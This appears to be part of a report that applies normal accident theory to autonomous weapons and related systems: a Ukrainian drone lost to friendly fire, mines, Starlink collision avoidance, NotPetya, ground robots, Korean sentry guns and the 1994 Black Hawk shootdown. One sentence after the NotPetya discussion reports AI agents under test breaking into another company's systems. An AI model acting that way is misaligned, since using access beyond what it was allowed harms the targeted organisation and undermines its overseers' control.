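| The monitoring system marks the drone as hostile | The launching crew's notice no longer protects it | One label guides both the jammers and the interceptor crews |
| Ukrainian jammers cut the radio link | The operator can't steer the drone | Friendly jamming sets off the fallback routine |
| The drone flies to its reserve point | It can stay in the air without an operator | Its route now depends on a point near Ukrainian troops |
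| It circles there | It needs no instruction to keep waiting | People nearby have to guess what it is doing |
| Interceptor crews destroy it | The launching crew has no chance to explain | The decision depends on the label and the circling |

The drone flew to the reserve point and circled on its own, but people and a shared display provided all the other links.

Accounts differ on the order of events. Новини Донбасу, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that the drone was jammed, began to circle, and was then labeled hostile. That sequence is fairly linear, because each mistake leads to the next. In the account of a specialist quoted by Focus, the hostile label came first and prompted the jamming, which made the drone circle, and the circling seemed to confirm the label. This feedback loop would make the sequence complex. The direct quotation is the better evidence, though it is still one specialist's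 reconstruction.

The fallback routine may also have made the drone look more like an enemy. The V2U and the Switchblade have similar shapes, and Beskrestnov admitted that he would not have told them apart quickly if he had not studied the Switchblade. Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* describes the V2U as harder to jam than other drones, so a drone that kept circling under heavy jamming was behaving much as a crew would expect a V2U to.

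Новини Донбасу reports that interceptor pilots have only seconds to identify a target. A Switchblade can fly for 40 to 45 minutes, so this one might have circled long enough for someone to phone neighbouring units. But the crews had no obvious reason to wait, since the drone's behaviour matched the display.

It is hard to say whether more autonomy would have saved the drone. Without a fallback routine, it would probably have crashed when it lost contact with its operator. If its software could have completed the attack alone, it might have flown on towards its target and out of range of the jammers. Its designers had given it enough autonomy to survive losing contact, but no way to identify its owner to others.

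### Why autonomy might loosen coupling

A weapon that can act alone keeps working when the network fails. Suppose a remotely controlled drone needs a control station, a relay and a satellite link, and each works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three work at the same time only 73 per cent of the time. A drone that needs none of them after launch avoids those failures, and a broken relay stops only the drones that still depend on it.

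Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, quotes a 2015 Pentagon assessment that places autonomous systems on a spectrum from tightly to loosely coupled with humans. At the tight end, a machine might alert a soldier to a threat and let the soldier decide what to do. At the loose end, an aircraft might attack targets where jamming makes remote control impossible. Hall, a retired US Air Force colonel, lists as one advantage of autonomy that a system can keep operating without communications.

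However, part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "loosely coupled". The assessment uses the term for a machine that receives little human input, whereas Perrow uses it for a system that has slack. A Harpy that nobody can recall is therefore loosely coupled in the Pentagon's sense and tightly coupled in Perrow's.

Simon Atkinson and James Moffat's 2005 book *The Agile Organization* comes closer to Perrow's meaning. It calls a networked force loosely coupled when its units know the commander's overall intent and are free to decide how to achieve it. The Dutch military researcher Eric-Hans Kramer traces the reasoning behind such forces in *Have ICT innovations turned the principle of “organizational choice” into the principle of “infinite freedom”?* (2016). Units share information over data links to form a common picture of the battle. They can then coordinate directly with one another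 instead of waiting for headquarters, so a delay or mistake there need not stop them.

Supporters of the idea that local autonomy loosens coupling borrow an example from complexity science. No central office tells a city's bakeries how much bread to make, yet the city gets its bread. If one bakery burns a batch, customers can go to another. The error stays local because each bakery can work without the others and nobody suffers much if bread arrives an hour late.

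Kramer accepts the example for bakeries but not for closely integrated forces that must act quickly. Unlike two bakeries, the crews of a jammer and a friendly drone can't make opposite decisions without endangering each other, even if each crew does its job well.

### Why autonomy might tighten coupling

Local autonomy can also remove the human pause between detection and firing. In 2014, van Bezooijen and Kramer applied normal accident theory to mission command, in which headquarters sets the aim and subordinates choose the method. They argued that armies use information technology to react faster by removing slack, and that "being quicker is a form of tighter coupling". The same reasoning applies when a machine takes over the decision, because a person who checks a target gives someone else time to correct a mistake.

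Ukrainian air defence may be moving in this direction. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that new interceptors automate 95 per cent of the process. That percentage does not measure slack, because the human pause may survive if the remaining 5 per cent includes the decision to fire, but not if a person merely launches the drone. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the ten quadcopters in the 2024 test near Bakhmut had no human pause.

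How much this tightens coupling depends on how people would have used the pause. Human pilots destroyed the Switchblade, but an automatic interceptor that could read the launching crew's notice might not have. As with Patriot crews, a pause offers little protection if people always accept the machine's label, a danger Horowitz and colleagues call "automation bias".

Pausing can also let enemy drones escape. In UNIAN's *"Дружественный огонь" ценой $300 тысяч*, Beskrestnov says that Ukrainian pilots sometimes shoot down their own long-range drones, which cost $300,000 each. Other pilots spare unfamiliar aircraft because they fear the aircraft belong to Ukraine's intelligence services, and some of these turn out to be Russian drones on their way home. Russian forces may have noticed this hesitation. The Ukrainian unit quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian forces shoot down new Russian drone* says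 the Russians see the new drone's main advantage as the likelihood that Ukrainian troops will mistake it for their own.

Autonomy may also tighten coupling by forcing others to react to behaviour they can't ask about. People on the ground can radio a pilot to find out why an aircraft is circling, but they would get no reply from a drone that has lost contact. Forsal's *Ukraiński operator zestrzelił amerykański dron! Potem to jeszcze opublikował* reports that most drones at the front have no advanced IFF equipment, so even an automatic query would get no answer. The people below then have to act on the worst plausible explanation, much as commanders do when an opponent's nuclear forces go on alert.

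### A Dutch drone unit in Afghanistan

Better communications would solve only part of this problem. Kramer describes a Dutch artillery unit that flew reconnaissance drones in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. The unit had trained in restricted airspace at home, so it had little experience of sharing airspace with other aircraft. One of its drones nearly hit an Apache helicopter just after launch.

Other units did not understand the drone either. The control tower ordered take-offs at exact times, but the engine had to warm up first. Controllers expected the drone to see and avoid other aircraft, although its camera pointed at the ground. Intelligence staff asked for a search for a red car, but the camera was black-and-white. The drone's radio couldn't reach some of the units whose work the drone affected.

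Kramer distinguishes between knowing what another unit is doing and knowing how its work affects your own. A perfect radio link would have helped with the first, but the tower still would not have asked about engine temperature, because nobody there knew it mattered. The units discovered most of these effects only when something went wrong.

The Switchblade's crew faced a similar difficulty. To prevent the accident, they would have had to know that jamming could send their drone to its reserve point, and that another unit hunted drones in that area. Such knowledge matters more when a weapon is autonomous, because the weapon has no pilot on board who can improvise when the connection becomes apparent.

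Kramer anticipates the objections that the drone unit was unusually ill-prepared and that the task force lacked the advanced data links that supporters of networked warfare recommend. He replies that research found similar patterns in other units and missions, and that the main problem was a lack of understanding rather than information. Both replies are reasonable, but the case is weaker evidence for tight coupling than for complexity. Most of the misunderstandings caused delay and confusion, which people sorted out in meetings. Only the near-collision shows how a hidden connection could cause harm before anyone had time to intervene.

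### Whether decentralising lowers coupling

Williams and Yampolskiy claim that decentralisation reduces coupling and increases complexity, while centralisation does the reverse. This restates Perrow's dilemma of central and local control as a trade-off. If they are right, decentralising a weapon network would move it down and to the right on Perrow's chart.

The Switchblade incident fits the claim about complexity, because the drone's fallback routine interacted with a jammer and a monitoring system in a way that apparently nobody had planned. It fits the claim about coupling less well. The drone depended less on its operator, but the label and the jamming still connected it to other Ukrainian units, and these connections worked quickly enough to destroy it.

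Van Bezooijen and Kramer more cautiously conclude that networked forces need decentralised command, but only if the groups of units depend weakly on one another. On this view, someone has to organise the force so that these connections are weak before units are given more freedom, because the freedom itself does not loosen them.

Kramer adds that specialisation makes this difficult. If one unit has the drones, another the jammers and a third the interceptors, almost every task requires several units to coordinate. The Dutch task force had 49 units. Connecting each one to every other would take 1,176 links, whereas four larger units would need only six. The number of links is a better guide to complexity than to coupling, because a thousand links that allow a day's delay can be safer than one that allows only a second's. But it still makes connecting every autonomous weapon to every other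 a poor way to obtain loose coupling.

Williams and Yampolskiy explain that high reliability theorists would avoid the trade-off by letting people on the spot make decisions and relying on shared goals and culture to keep those decisions consistent. That may work for crews who train together, but an autonomous weapon has no culture. Its designers would have to write the common priorities into its rules, including what to do when it meets a friendly system its designers had not heard of.

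The theory has to account for what Williams and Yampolskiy call "practical drift", in which local habits gradually move away from written procedure. Drift does little harm while units work separately, but if an emergency forces them to work closely together, they find that they no longer follow the same rules. Jammer crews and drone crews who usually operate apart could drift in this way. Drift probably does not explain the whole Switchblade incident, because the launching crew had followed the procedure.

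### Three kinds of coupling

The two arguments conflict less if coupling to headquarters, coupling between weapons, and coupling between a weapon's own steps are treated separately.

Coupling to headquarters is how quickly a failure at headquarters, or in the link to it, affects the weapon. Local autonomy usually loosens this coupling because the weapon can keep operating without headquarters. But that autonomy can also prevent headquarters from correcting the weapon's own mistakes.

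**Coupling between weapons** is how quickly one weapon's behaviour forces another to act. Autonomy has no fixed effect on it. Two munitions searching separate valleys may never affect each other, but a silent drone above friendly troops requires an immediate response. Crowding also affects coupling, and Beskrestnov expects friendly fire to increase as Ukraine adds interceptors and pilots, even if no individual drone becomes more autonomous.

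A weapon's own steps are tightly coupled when little time or choice remains between detecting, identifying and attacking a target. Autonomy tightens this coupling when software replaces a person who would have used the time between steps to check.

No published source divides these systems in this way, so the table applies Perrow's checklist to each kind of coupling.

| System | To headquarters or operator | Between weapons | Between its own steps |
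|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 after losing contact | Loose: it stays in the air | Tight near friendly interceptors | Loose: it circles instead of attacking |
| Interceptor with a human pilot | Tight: it needs its pilot | Tight when its target may be friendly | Fairly tight: the pilot may have seconds |
| Interceptor that decides to fire by itself | Looser | Tight when its target may be friendly | Tight |
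| The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut | Loose if they need no link after launch | Loose if no friendly forces are nearby | Tight |

Confidence is medium for the Switchblade and low for the other three, because little about their software is public.

Perrow's chart has only one axis for coupling, so each network needs a single position on it. It makes sense to base that position on the kind of coupling through which the failure in question would spread. For a radio breakdown, that is coupling to headquarters, which local autonomy loosens, moving the network down the chart. For friendly fire, the other two kinds matter more. The network that destroyed the Switchblade therefore belongs in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant (medium confidence), although the drone was waiting for an operator and had not attacked anything.

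Armies may notice the benefit of local autonomy more easily than the harm. A drone that completes its mission under jamming is an obvious success. A friendly drone that another unit shoots down can look like a success too, as the Switchblade did until Beskrestnov watched the video. He says that people regularly send him wreckage to study and that he recognises some of it as Ukrainian. Without a count of such losses, nobody can say whether local autonomy saves more drones from jamming than it exposes to friendly fire.

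## Undersea, space, cyber and land systems compared

Ukrainian crews destroyed the Switchblade in crowded airspace after it had lost contact with its operator. Where a weapon operates strongly affects how often it loses contact and how much is around it when it does. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) says that autonomous weapons will probably be both highly complex and very tightly coupled. A comparison of systems under water, in orbit, on computer networks and on the ground suggests that this prediction is too broad.

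The same four questions apply to each system. The first two, how fast a failure spreads and whether anyone can recall the system, mainly concern coupling. The other two, what else shares the space and what operators can see, mainly concern complexity. Perrow did not chart these systems, so the placements here come from applying his checklist to them.

### Mines and uncrewed submarines

The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, was a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. The mine listened for submarines and, when a sound matched its criteria, released the torpedo, which then homed in on the target. It was an autonomous weapon by this report's definition, although its technology was decades older than the software on the Zaporizhzhia drones.

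While a mine of this kind waits, it is fairly loosely coupled to everything else. It doesn't chase anything, a malfunction in one mine need not set off another mine, and deep water contains few vessels. A navy that knows where its mines are can send its own submarines around them. But only headquarters can use this slack, because radio waves hardly penetrate sea water and an order to hold fire is unlikely to reach the capsule.

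Once the torpedo is launched, there is very little time. At 40 knots it would cover about 1.2 kilometres a minute and reach a stationary submarine three kilometres away in under two and a half minutes. If the submarine were friendly, its crew might hear the torpedo and try to escape, but nobody ashore would know that anything had happened.

A large uncrewed submarine also moves and makes more decisions. Suppose one travels at three knots and surfaces every 12 hours to exchange messages. If its navigation fails just after a contact, it can travel 36 nautical miles (67 kilometres) before anyone can correct it. This matters little if the vessel is mapping the seabed, but an armed one may attack before the correction arrives.

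UNIDIR expects operators to give remote submersibles considerable freedom to decide because regular communication is difficult, and warns that this could hide interactions from the operators. Commanders may also limit contact deliberately if they value radio silence more than the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down. In a crisis, a commander might lengthen the gap between messages to keep a submarine hidden, which would tighten the submarine's coupling.

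The CAPTOR probably belongs on the linear side of the chart, moderately coupled while it waits and tightly coupled once it fires. An armed uncrewed submarine would be further right, toward complex interactions. Confidence in both placements is low because navies publish almost nothing about mistaken releases or lost vessels. The lack of known accidents is weak evidence of safety, since few people would witness one undersea. Rules requiring mines to disarm themselves would only limit how long a mistake remains possible.

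### Collision avoidance in orbit

Satellite operators can track most large objects near their satellites and can usually reach the satellites by radio. The difficulty is that orbits are crowded and two objects 550 kilometres up typically meet at about 10 kilometres per second.

Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, avoids collisions automatically. Satellite operators and the US military predict where objects will be, and the website Space-Track distributes warnings of close approaches. If the risk of a collision exceeds a threshold, the Starlink satellite usually changes its speed slightly so that it reaches the point where the paths cross earlier or later than the other object.

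SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its first-generation satellites had made 65,137 manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites 142,015 between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026. Together, that is one manoeuvre every 76 seconds on average, too often for people to consider each one carefully. According to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, the total for the previous six months was 148,696.

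These numbers don't count near misses. SpaceX satellites move if the chance of a collision is greater than 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had removed a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented 0.06 collisions on average. Many of the risks were higher, so the real figure is larger, but most of the satellites would not have collided with anything even if they hadn't moved. De Selding also cautions in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had lowered its threshold during an earlier increase in manoeuvres, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

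SpaceX reported 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce the collision risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. In 19 of them, predictions for the other object were inconsistent, inaccurate or late. The other three occurred because Space-Track was temporarily unavailable and a warning did not arrive in time. Many operators depend on Space-Track, which makes it a common-mode connection between them.

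Collision avoidance in Starlink's orbits has some designed-in slack. When another operator's satellite passes through, the two companies typically agree that the passing satellite will manoeuvre early if necessary. The Starlink satellite can still move later if the other does nothing or too little. This works only if operators talk to each other, and SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predictions nor contact details.

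#### Chains of manoeuvres

A satellite that avoids one collision may create the risk of another. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how a satellite that slows down to avoid debris can drift closer to a neighbour in its own constellation. The neighbour then moves to restore a safe distance, which brings it closer to the next satellite, and so on.

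In June 2023 a small NASA weather satellite approached Starlink-2068 with a collision risk of 1.64 in 100,000, above SpaceX's threshold at the time of 1 in 100,000. Chen and colleagues traced the 22-step chain that followed. A fragment from Russia's 2021 anti-satellite weapon test led to 27 additional manoeuvres, and the most they found after a single external threat was 41.

A chain of movements dies out or grows depending on how strongly each satellite reacts to its neighbour. If each one moves 5 per cent more than its neighbour did, the movement almost triples over 22 steps. If each moves 5 per cent less, it shrinks to about a third. But weaker reactions let the gaps between satellites shrink, so the operator has to space them further apart to begin with and can fit fewer into the same orbits.

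SpaceX has said its careful design prevents most conflicts between its own satellites. Chen and colleagues agree that the spacing is well chosen, but found that most high-risk encounters were still between Starlink satellites. They inferred the chains from tracking data, and they have a reason to emphasise the current control method's faults because they propose their own. SpaceX's 2026 list of the ten objects it avoided most often contains only other operators' satellites, but these account for less than 7 per cent of the manoeuvres, so the list doesn't settle the dispute.

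#### Debris and military satellites

A solar storm or a software fault could stop the manoeuvres altogether. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) calculated that a possible collision would then occur after an average of 164 days with the objects in orbit in January 2018, and after 5.5 days with those in orbit in June 2025. By their formula, the chance of at least one possible collision during a one-day outage rose from 0.6 to 17 per cent. They count two satellites passing within 10 metres as a possible collision, so the first actual crash would probably take longer.

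A crash in orbit creates fragments that can hit other satellites and create more fragments. If this happens faster than the thin upper atmosphere drags debris down, debris keeps accumulating. Thiele and colleagues expect the early phase to take decades to centuries, and note that some researchers think it has already begun. Operators would have plenty of time to launch fewer satellites or remove dead ones, but they could not recall the fragments already in orbit. A single coupling axis represents a debris cascade poorly because the cascade is slow but still very hard to stop.

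Little is public about armed or manoeuvring military satellites. In 2020 the United States accused Russia of testing a weapon from a satellite, which Russia denied. Starlink's data show only that military satellites operate in the same space as its own. Starlink satellites manoeuvred 1,057 times to avoid one Chinese Yaogan satellite, part of a series that Western analysts generally consider military. In another case, a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk from a manoeuvring Russian satellite whose operator had supplied no predictions of its path. Starlink's filing doesn't specify the Russian satellite's purpose.

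Starlink's collision avoidance belongs on the right (complex) side of the chart and in the upper (tightly coupled) half, with medium confidence in both placements. It sits below Patriot in automatic mode because its satellites usually have hours or days of warning and operators can send them new software. A military constellation that hid its movements would probably be further right, because its neighbours could not predict them, but there is too little evidence to place it more exactly.

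### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world. It resembled ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, but it essentially destroyed the data (Fortune, 2018). Most of the damage was in Ukraine, where the malware affected radiation monitors at Chernobyl, but it also reached the rest of Europe, the United States, Australia and Russia.

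According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*, the CIA attributed the NotPetya attack to hackers connected to Russian military intelligence. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers too. If the CIA is right, those infections suggest that the attackers had little control over where the malware spread.

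NotPetya used two tools to spread between computers. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows. A security update fixed the flaw, but millions of machines had not received it, even though earlier malware, WannaCry, had used the same flaw in May. Mimikatz extracted passwords from a computer's memory. Columbia SIPA (2022) explains that this combination let NotPetya infect machines that had received the update. One computer without the update could contain an administrator's password that gave access to hundreds of updated ones. Shared passwords therefore connected machines that looked separate, so a company could not judge its risk by counting how many it had updated.

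The Danish shipping company Maersk had very little time to respond. According to a *Wired* account that the cybersecurity company ISSP republished, employees were running through the headquarters within half an hour, telling colleagues to switch off their computers. Some jumped over key-card gates that the malware had disabled. Disconnecting the global network took more than two hours. WannaCry had spread to as many as 10,000 computers an hour, a rate that would add 20,000 infections in two hours.

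The attack disrupted loading and unloading at 76 Maersk ports. A program for office work in Ukraine had affected cranes and lorries on other continents, through a connection that few people at those ports could have known about. Maersk recovered partly because of an unplanned buffer, a power cut in Ghana that had taken one important server offline before the malware could reach it.

A page on Zinio, a digital newsstand, lists losses of $300 million for Maersk and $870 million for the pharmaceutical company Merck. With four other companies, all based outside Ukraine, the listed losses total about $2.3 billion. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

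NotPetya belongs in the top right corner of the chart (high confidence on coupling, medium on interactions). It selected its next victims without an operator, there is no sign that its makers could recall it, and the main defence was to pull out cables. Some cyber attacks are less tightly coupled, because an operator who breaks into one network by hand can stop after each step. It is unclear whether NotPetya was a system accident, since its makers intended it to destroy data and only its reach may have surprised them.

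In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which is evidence that more recent software can also coordinate.

### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

The Droid TW 12.7 is a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that one defended an important intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Airborne drones watched for Russian soldiers, and an operator about ten kilometres away fired the gun. A spokesperson for the Ukrainian corps that used the robot said it had stopped every attempted breakthrough without any Ukrainian deaths.

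A person made the decision to fire, so the Droid was not an autonomous weapon. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes most ground robots as remotely operated, with autonomy mainly for specific tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. The Droid is best treated as a baseline on Perrow's chart, from which more autonomy might move a robot.

An armed ground robot is loosely coupled because it moves slowly, its gun reaches only a small area, and it can stop when it loses contact, whereas an airborne drone has to keep flying or land. A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. The main reasons are Russian drones and rough ground. These failures are costly, but a robot stuck in a ditch rarely endangers another one.

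Ground robots still have little slack. The corps spokesperson said there was never enough battery charge or ammunition. Jamming affects ground robots too, and fibre-optic cables limit their range and can break. Ukrainian forces have used Starlink to improve the robots' links, but crews also need radio backups and airborne relays. A fault in the satellite network could therefore disable many robots at once, even ones far apart, if their backups were weak.

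The ground is also more cluttered than the sea or the sky. RAND contrasts a battlefield with the streets of London, where self-driving taxis have traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings. People are even harder to classify. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman. A remote operator could see what they were doing, but an autonomous robot would have to distinguish surrender from many other movements. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that letting robots decide to kill would be "a very dangerous development" because children and elderly people still live in these areas.

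An armed ground robot whose operator can see and stop it belongs right of the middle of the chart, towards complex interactions, and in the lower half, where coupling is looser (medium confidence on coupling, low on interactions). The combat record is small. Khomenko (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 50,000 ground-robot missions in the first months of 2026, but these were for supplies and medical evacuation, so they are good evidence about how the robots drive but only weak evidence about how they shoot.

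### Sentry guns on the Korean border

Border guns work in a simpler setting. The South Korean SGR-A1 uses cameras, heat sensors and motion detectors to watch the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It can warn an intruder, recognise raised hands, and fire a light machine gun at targets up to 800 metres away. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) cites reports that the gun can fire by itself while an operator supervises. The manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, denied this and said a person had to authorise each shot.

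Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. Velez-Green considers this acceptable because the zone contains no civilians and the gun could help deter an attack. The rule makes the gun's behaviour fairly linear, since anyone can predict what it will target. But the rule depends on the zone staying empty, and a lost soldier or a defector would break that assumption. Velez-Green accepts that an operator might switch the gun off only after it had shot the first innocent person.

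An exchange of fire on 3 May 2020 shows how much slack human crews had on this border. At 7.41 a.m. a North Korean post fired four rounds at a South Korean one. United Nations Command (2020) could not establish whether this was deliberate. The Korean journalist Yang gives the sequence that followed:

- 7.51: The deputy commander of the post found three bullet marks.
- 7.56: A battalion commander ordered his troops to fire back.
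- 8.01 to 8.04: The crew tried to fire a heavy machine gun by remote control, but its firing pin had broken.
- 8.13: After a new order, soldiers moved a lighter gun into position and fired 15 rounds.
- 8.18: They fired another 15 rounds by hand from a heavy machine gun.

This was loose coupling by Perrow's checklist, because the soldiers could wait, change weapons and seek new orders. The broken firing pin also caused an unplanned delay. The soldiers used the 32 minutes to find a working gun, but nobody asked North Korea whether the shots had been a mistake. South Korea sent a message at 9.35, more than an hour after its troops had fired back.

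One morning in 2025, a South Korean heavy machine gun fired accidentally. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the army notified North Korea immediately and saw no unusual activity in response. The SGR-A1 would not necessarily have fired back in such a case, because it detects intruders, not shots from a distant post. A gun programmed to return fire might have done so within seconds, and two automatic guns facing each other would have left no time for the army to notify the other side.

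Short range is also a limited safeguard, because the heavy gun can fire more than seven kilometres and the zone is only about four kilometres wide. The gun can fire 600 rounds a minute, so it could fire 50 rounds in the time an operator would need to stop it, if that took five seconds. An SGR-A1 in automatic mode, if it has one, therefore belongs on the linear side of the chart and in the upper half for coupling (low confidence).

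### The four questions side by side

The medium explains some of these differences, since water blocks radio and a failure can spread across the world through a computer network in minutes. But the Droid and an automatic sentry gun are both land systems, and the difference between them comes more from human control than from the medium.

| System | How fast a failure spreads | Recall | What shares the space | What operators see | Place on the chart |
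|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR mine | Not at all while it waits; minutes after release | Late or impossible | Few vessels | Almost nothing | Linear side; middle for coupling, then tight (low confidence) |
| Starlink collision avoidance | Hours to days; decades for a debris cascade | Satellites yes, debris no | Thousands of satellites and fragments | Most large objects, with errors | Complex side; upper half for coupling (medium) |
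| NotPetya | Minutes to hours | None known | Any connected computer with the same weaknesses | Very little until machines failed | Complex and tight (high on coupling, medium on interactions) |
| Droid with a remote operator | Usually stays with one robot | Yes, while the link works | Soldiers, civilians, obstacles and other drones | Video from the robot and from above | Right of the middle; lower half for coupling (medium on coupling, low on interactions) |
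| SGR-A1 in automatic mode | Seconds | Yes, but probably after the first shots | Few people, if the zone stays empty | Video and alarms | Linear side; upper half for coupling (low) |

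## Where to draw the system boundary

The system boundary is the analyst's choice of which parts, people and opponents to include in the system being placed on the chart. That choice can change a weapon's quadrant. The Droid robot, for example, sits in the lower half of the chart only if its remote operator counts as part of the system.

Perrow's chart plots aircraft and airways separately. In *Accidents, Normal* he also separates aircraft from the air transport system, which includes traffic control, weather information and airfields. The separation rules that loosened coupling in air traffic control did little to help a pilot whose engine had failed, so an analyst who looked only at the aircraft would miss most of the improvement.

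### The Black Hawk shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in this no-fly zone, killing all 26 people on board. Perrow's article wrongly places the accident over northern Iran in 1991. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, and Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* both give the correct date and place.

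Both pairs of aircraft were under the control of an AWACS, a radar aircraft with a team of controllers on board. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct what happened:

1. The helicopters entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a town near the border. They then took off for Irbil, much deeper in the zone.
2. About an hour after the helicopters first entered, the F-15s arrived to check the zone for hostile aircraft. Around then, mountains hid the helicopters from the AWACS, and the symbol that marked them disappeared from the controllers' screens.
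3. Two minutes later the lead F-15 detected a slow, low-flying aircraft. One IFF query found no match, and another found a match for only about a second.
4. The lead pilot reported the contact twice. The controllers first replied that they had nothing on radar there. The second time they confirmed a contact, but they did not say that it might be friendly.
5. Each F-15 flew past once. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks, which had extra fuel tanks on their wings, for Iraqi Hind helicopters. He asked his wingman to confirm this. The wingman answered "tally two", by which he later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then fired one missile.

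### Four placements of one shootdown

For a single F-15 and its pilot, the decision to fire was fairly linear, because a wrong identification leads predictably to a wrong shot. It was also loosely coupled, because the helicopters posed no threat and the pilot could have flown past again or asked for advice. One expert said a Hind could endanger an F-15 only if the fighter were practically parked in front of it. Coupling became tight only once the pilot launched the missile.

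Including the AWACS moves the system to the right, towards complexity. After the helicopters' signal faded, the computer kept moving their track across the screen at its last known speed and heading. A surveillance officer noticed a helicopter symbol with no track attached and put an arrow on the senior director's screen to query it. The director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. He later testified that the crew had dropped the symbol partly because commanders on the ground saw the same display and the crew did not want to send them a guess. He was on trial for negligent homicide, so he had a motive to present the decision as careful. If his explanation is true, the shared display was a common-mode connection, because dropping the symbol to keep the ground commanders' picture accurate also removed a warning for the crews in the air.

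Including the AWACS in the system also moves it toward tight coupling on Perrow's chart. The AWACS carried an officer with the authority to stop the attack, and the rules required pilots to report unidentified aircraft to him. Officials told GAO that the rules were meant "to slow a situation". But the pilots did not contact him, he expected them to ask for guidance, and they fired before anyone else intervened. The controllers had very little time because the lead pilot rushed when he didn't need to.

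The whole air operation, which also includes the Army and Air Force headquarters that planned the flights, had more hidden connections. The F-15s' radios used an anti-jamming mode that the Black Hawks' radios lacked. Pilots had orders to switch it off when talking to several other types of aircraft, but the orders didn't list Black Hawks. The operation's commander flew with an F-16 squadron whose leader had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedules, so the commander assumed that the F-15 pilots had them too.

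The planners, however, had months to correct such problems. Helicopter pilots had complained in October 1993 that fighters' radars locked on to them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they received new radios only after the shootdown. At the planners' level, the operation was complex but loosely coupled, like a university.

When the boundary covers three years, a single dot on Perrow's chart no longer describes the operation well. The operation ran without an accident while units changed how they worked, and then those changes all mattered within the same few minutes. The table applies Perrow's checklist to each boundary.

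| What counts as the system | Interactions | Coupling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One F-15 and its pilot, deciding whether to fire | Left of the middle | Loose until launch | Medium |
| Both F-15s and the AWACS, after the first radar contact | Right side | Upper half | High on interactions, medium on coupling |
| The air operation in an ordinary week | Right side | Lower half | Medium |
| The air operation over three years | Moves further right as habits diverge | Loose for three years, then tight for minutes | Medium |

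The first three rows are in three different quadrants, although the aircraft and the missiles are the same in each.

The boundary also affects how an investigator classifies the accident. If the system is only the fighter, this was a component failure accident, because a pilot misidentified a target. It comes closer to a system accident when the boundary includes the whole operation, because many arrangements that seemed reasonable separately combined badly. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called them avoidable, which fits Perrow's definition of a system accident less well. The missing IFF reply also remains unexplained. The Air Force's accident board blamed it on the helicopters' use of the wrong code, but GAO found that the F-15s should have received a reply to some queries whatever code the helicopters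 used.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook examined the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000). According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, he explains it separately at the individual, group and organisational levels, then links the levels through practical drift, the gradual move of local habits away from written procedure.

ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, a trade magazine article, describes the three dimensions of Snook's model: how tightly a situation couples people, the logic they act on, and time. Planners write common rules for times when units depend closely on one another, but on most days they don't. People replace rules that seem to waste effort with local habits, which appear safe because nothing goes wrong. The differences between units' habits matter only when an unusual event suddenly makes the units depend on one another.

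Leveson and colleagues describe several departures from the written procedures in Iraq.

| Written procedure | What people did | Why it seemed reasonable | Effect on 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters check the zone before other allied aircraft enter | Helicopters flew to Zakhu first, under an official exception | They made the trip often | The F-15 pilots, who did not know of the exception, expected no friendly helicopters |
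| One controller hands aircraft to another at the edge of the zone | The first controller kept the helicopters | They usually stayed close to the edge | The controller responsible for the zone did not know they were there |
| Aircraft change radio frequency inside the zone | Helicopters stayed on the outside frequency | Their radios lacked the anti-jamming mode | They could not hear the F-15 pilots |

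These habits worked while the helicopters made short trips near the border. The flight to Irbil took them deep into the zone, where the F-15s were looking for intruders. As a safeguard against drift, experienced instructors flew with each new AWACS crew to explain local practice, but on the day of the shootdown one was taking a break in the galley and another was napping.

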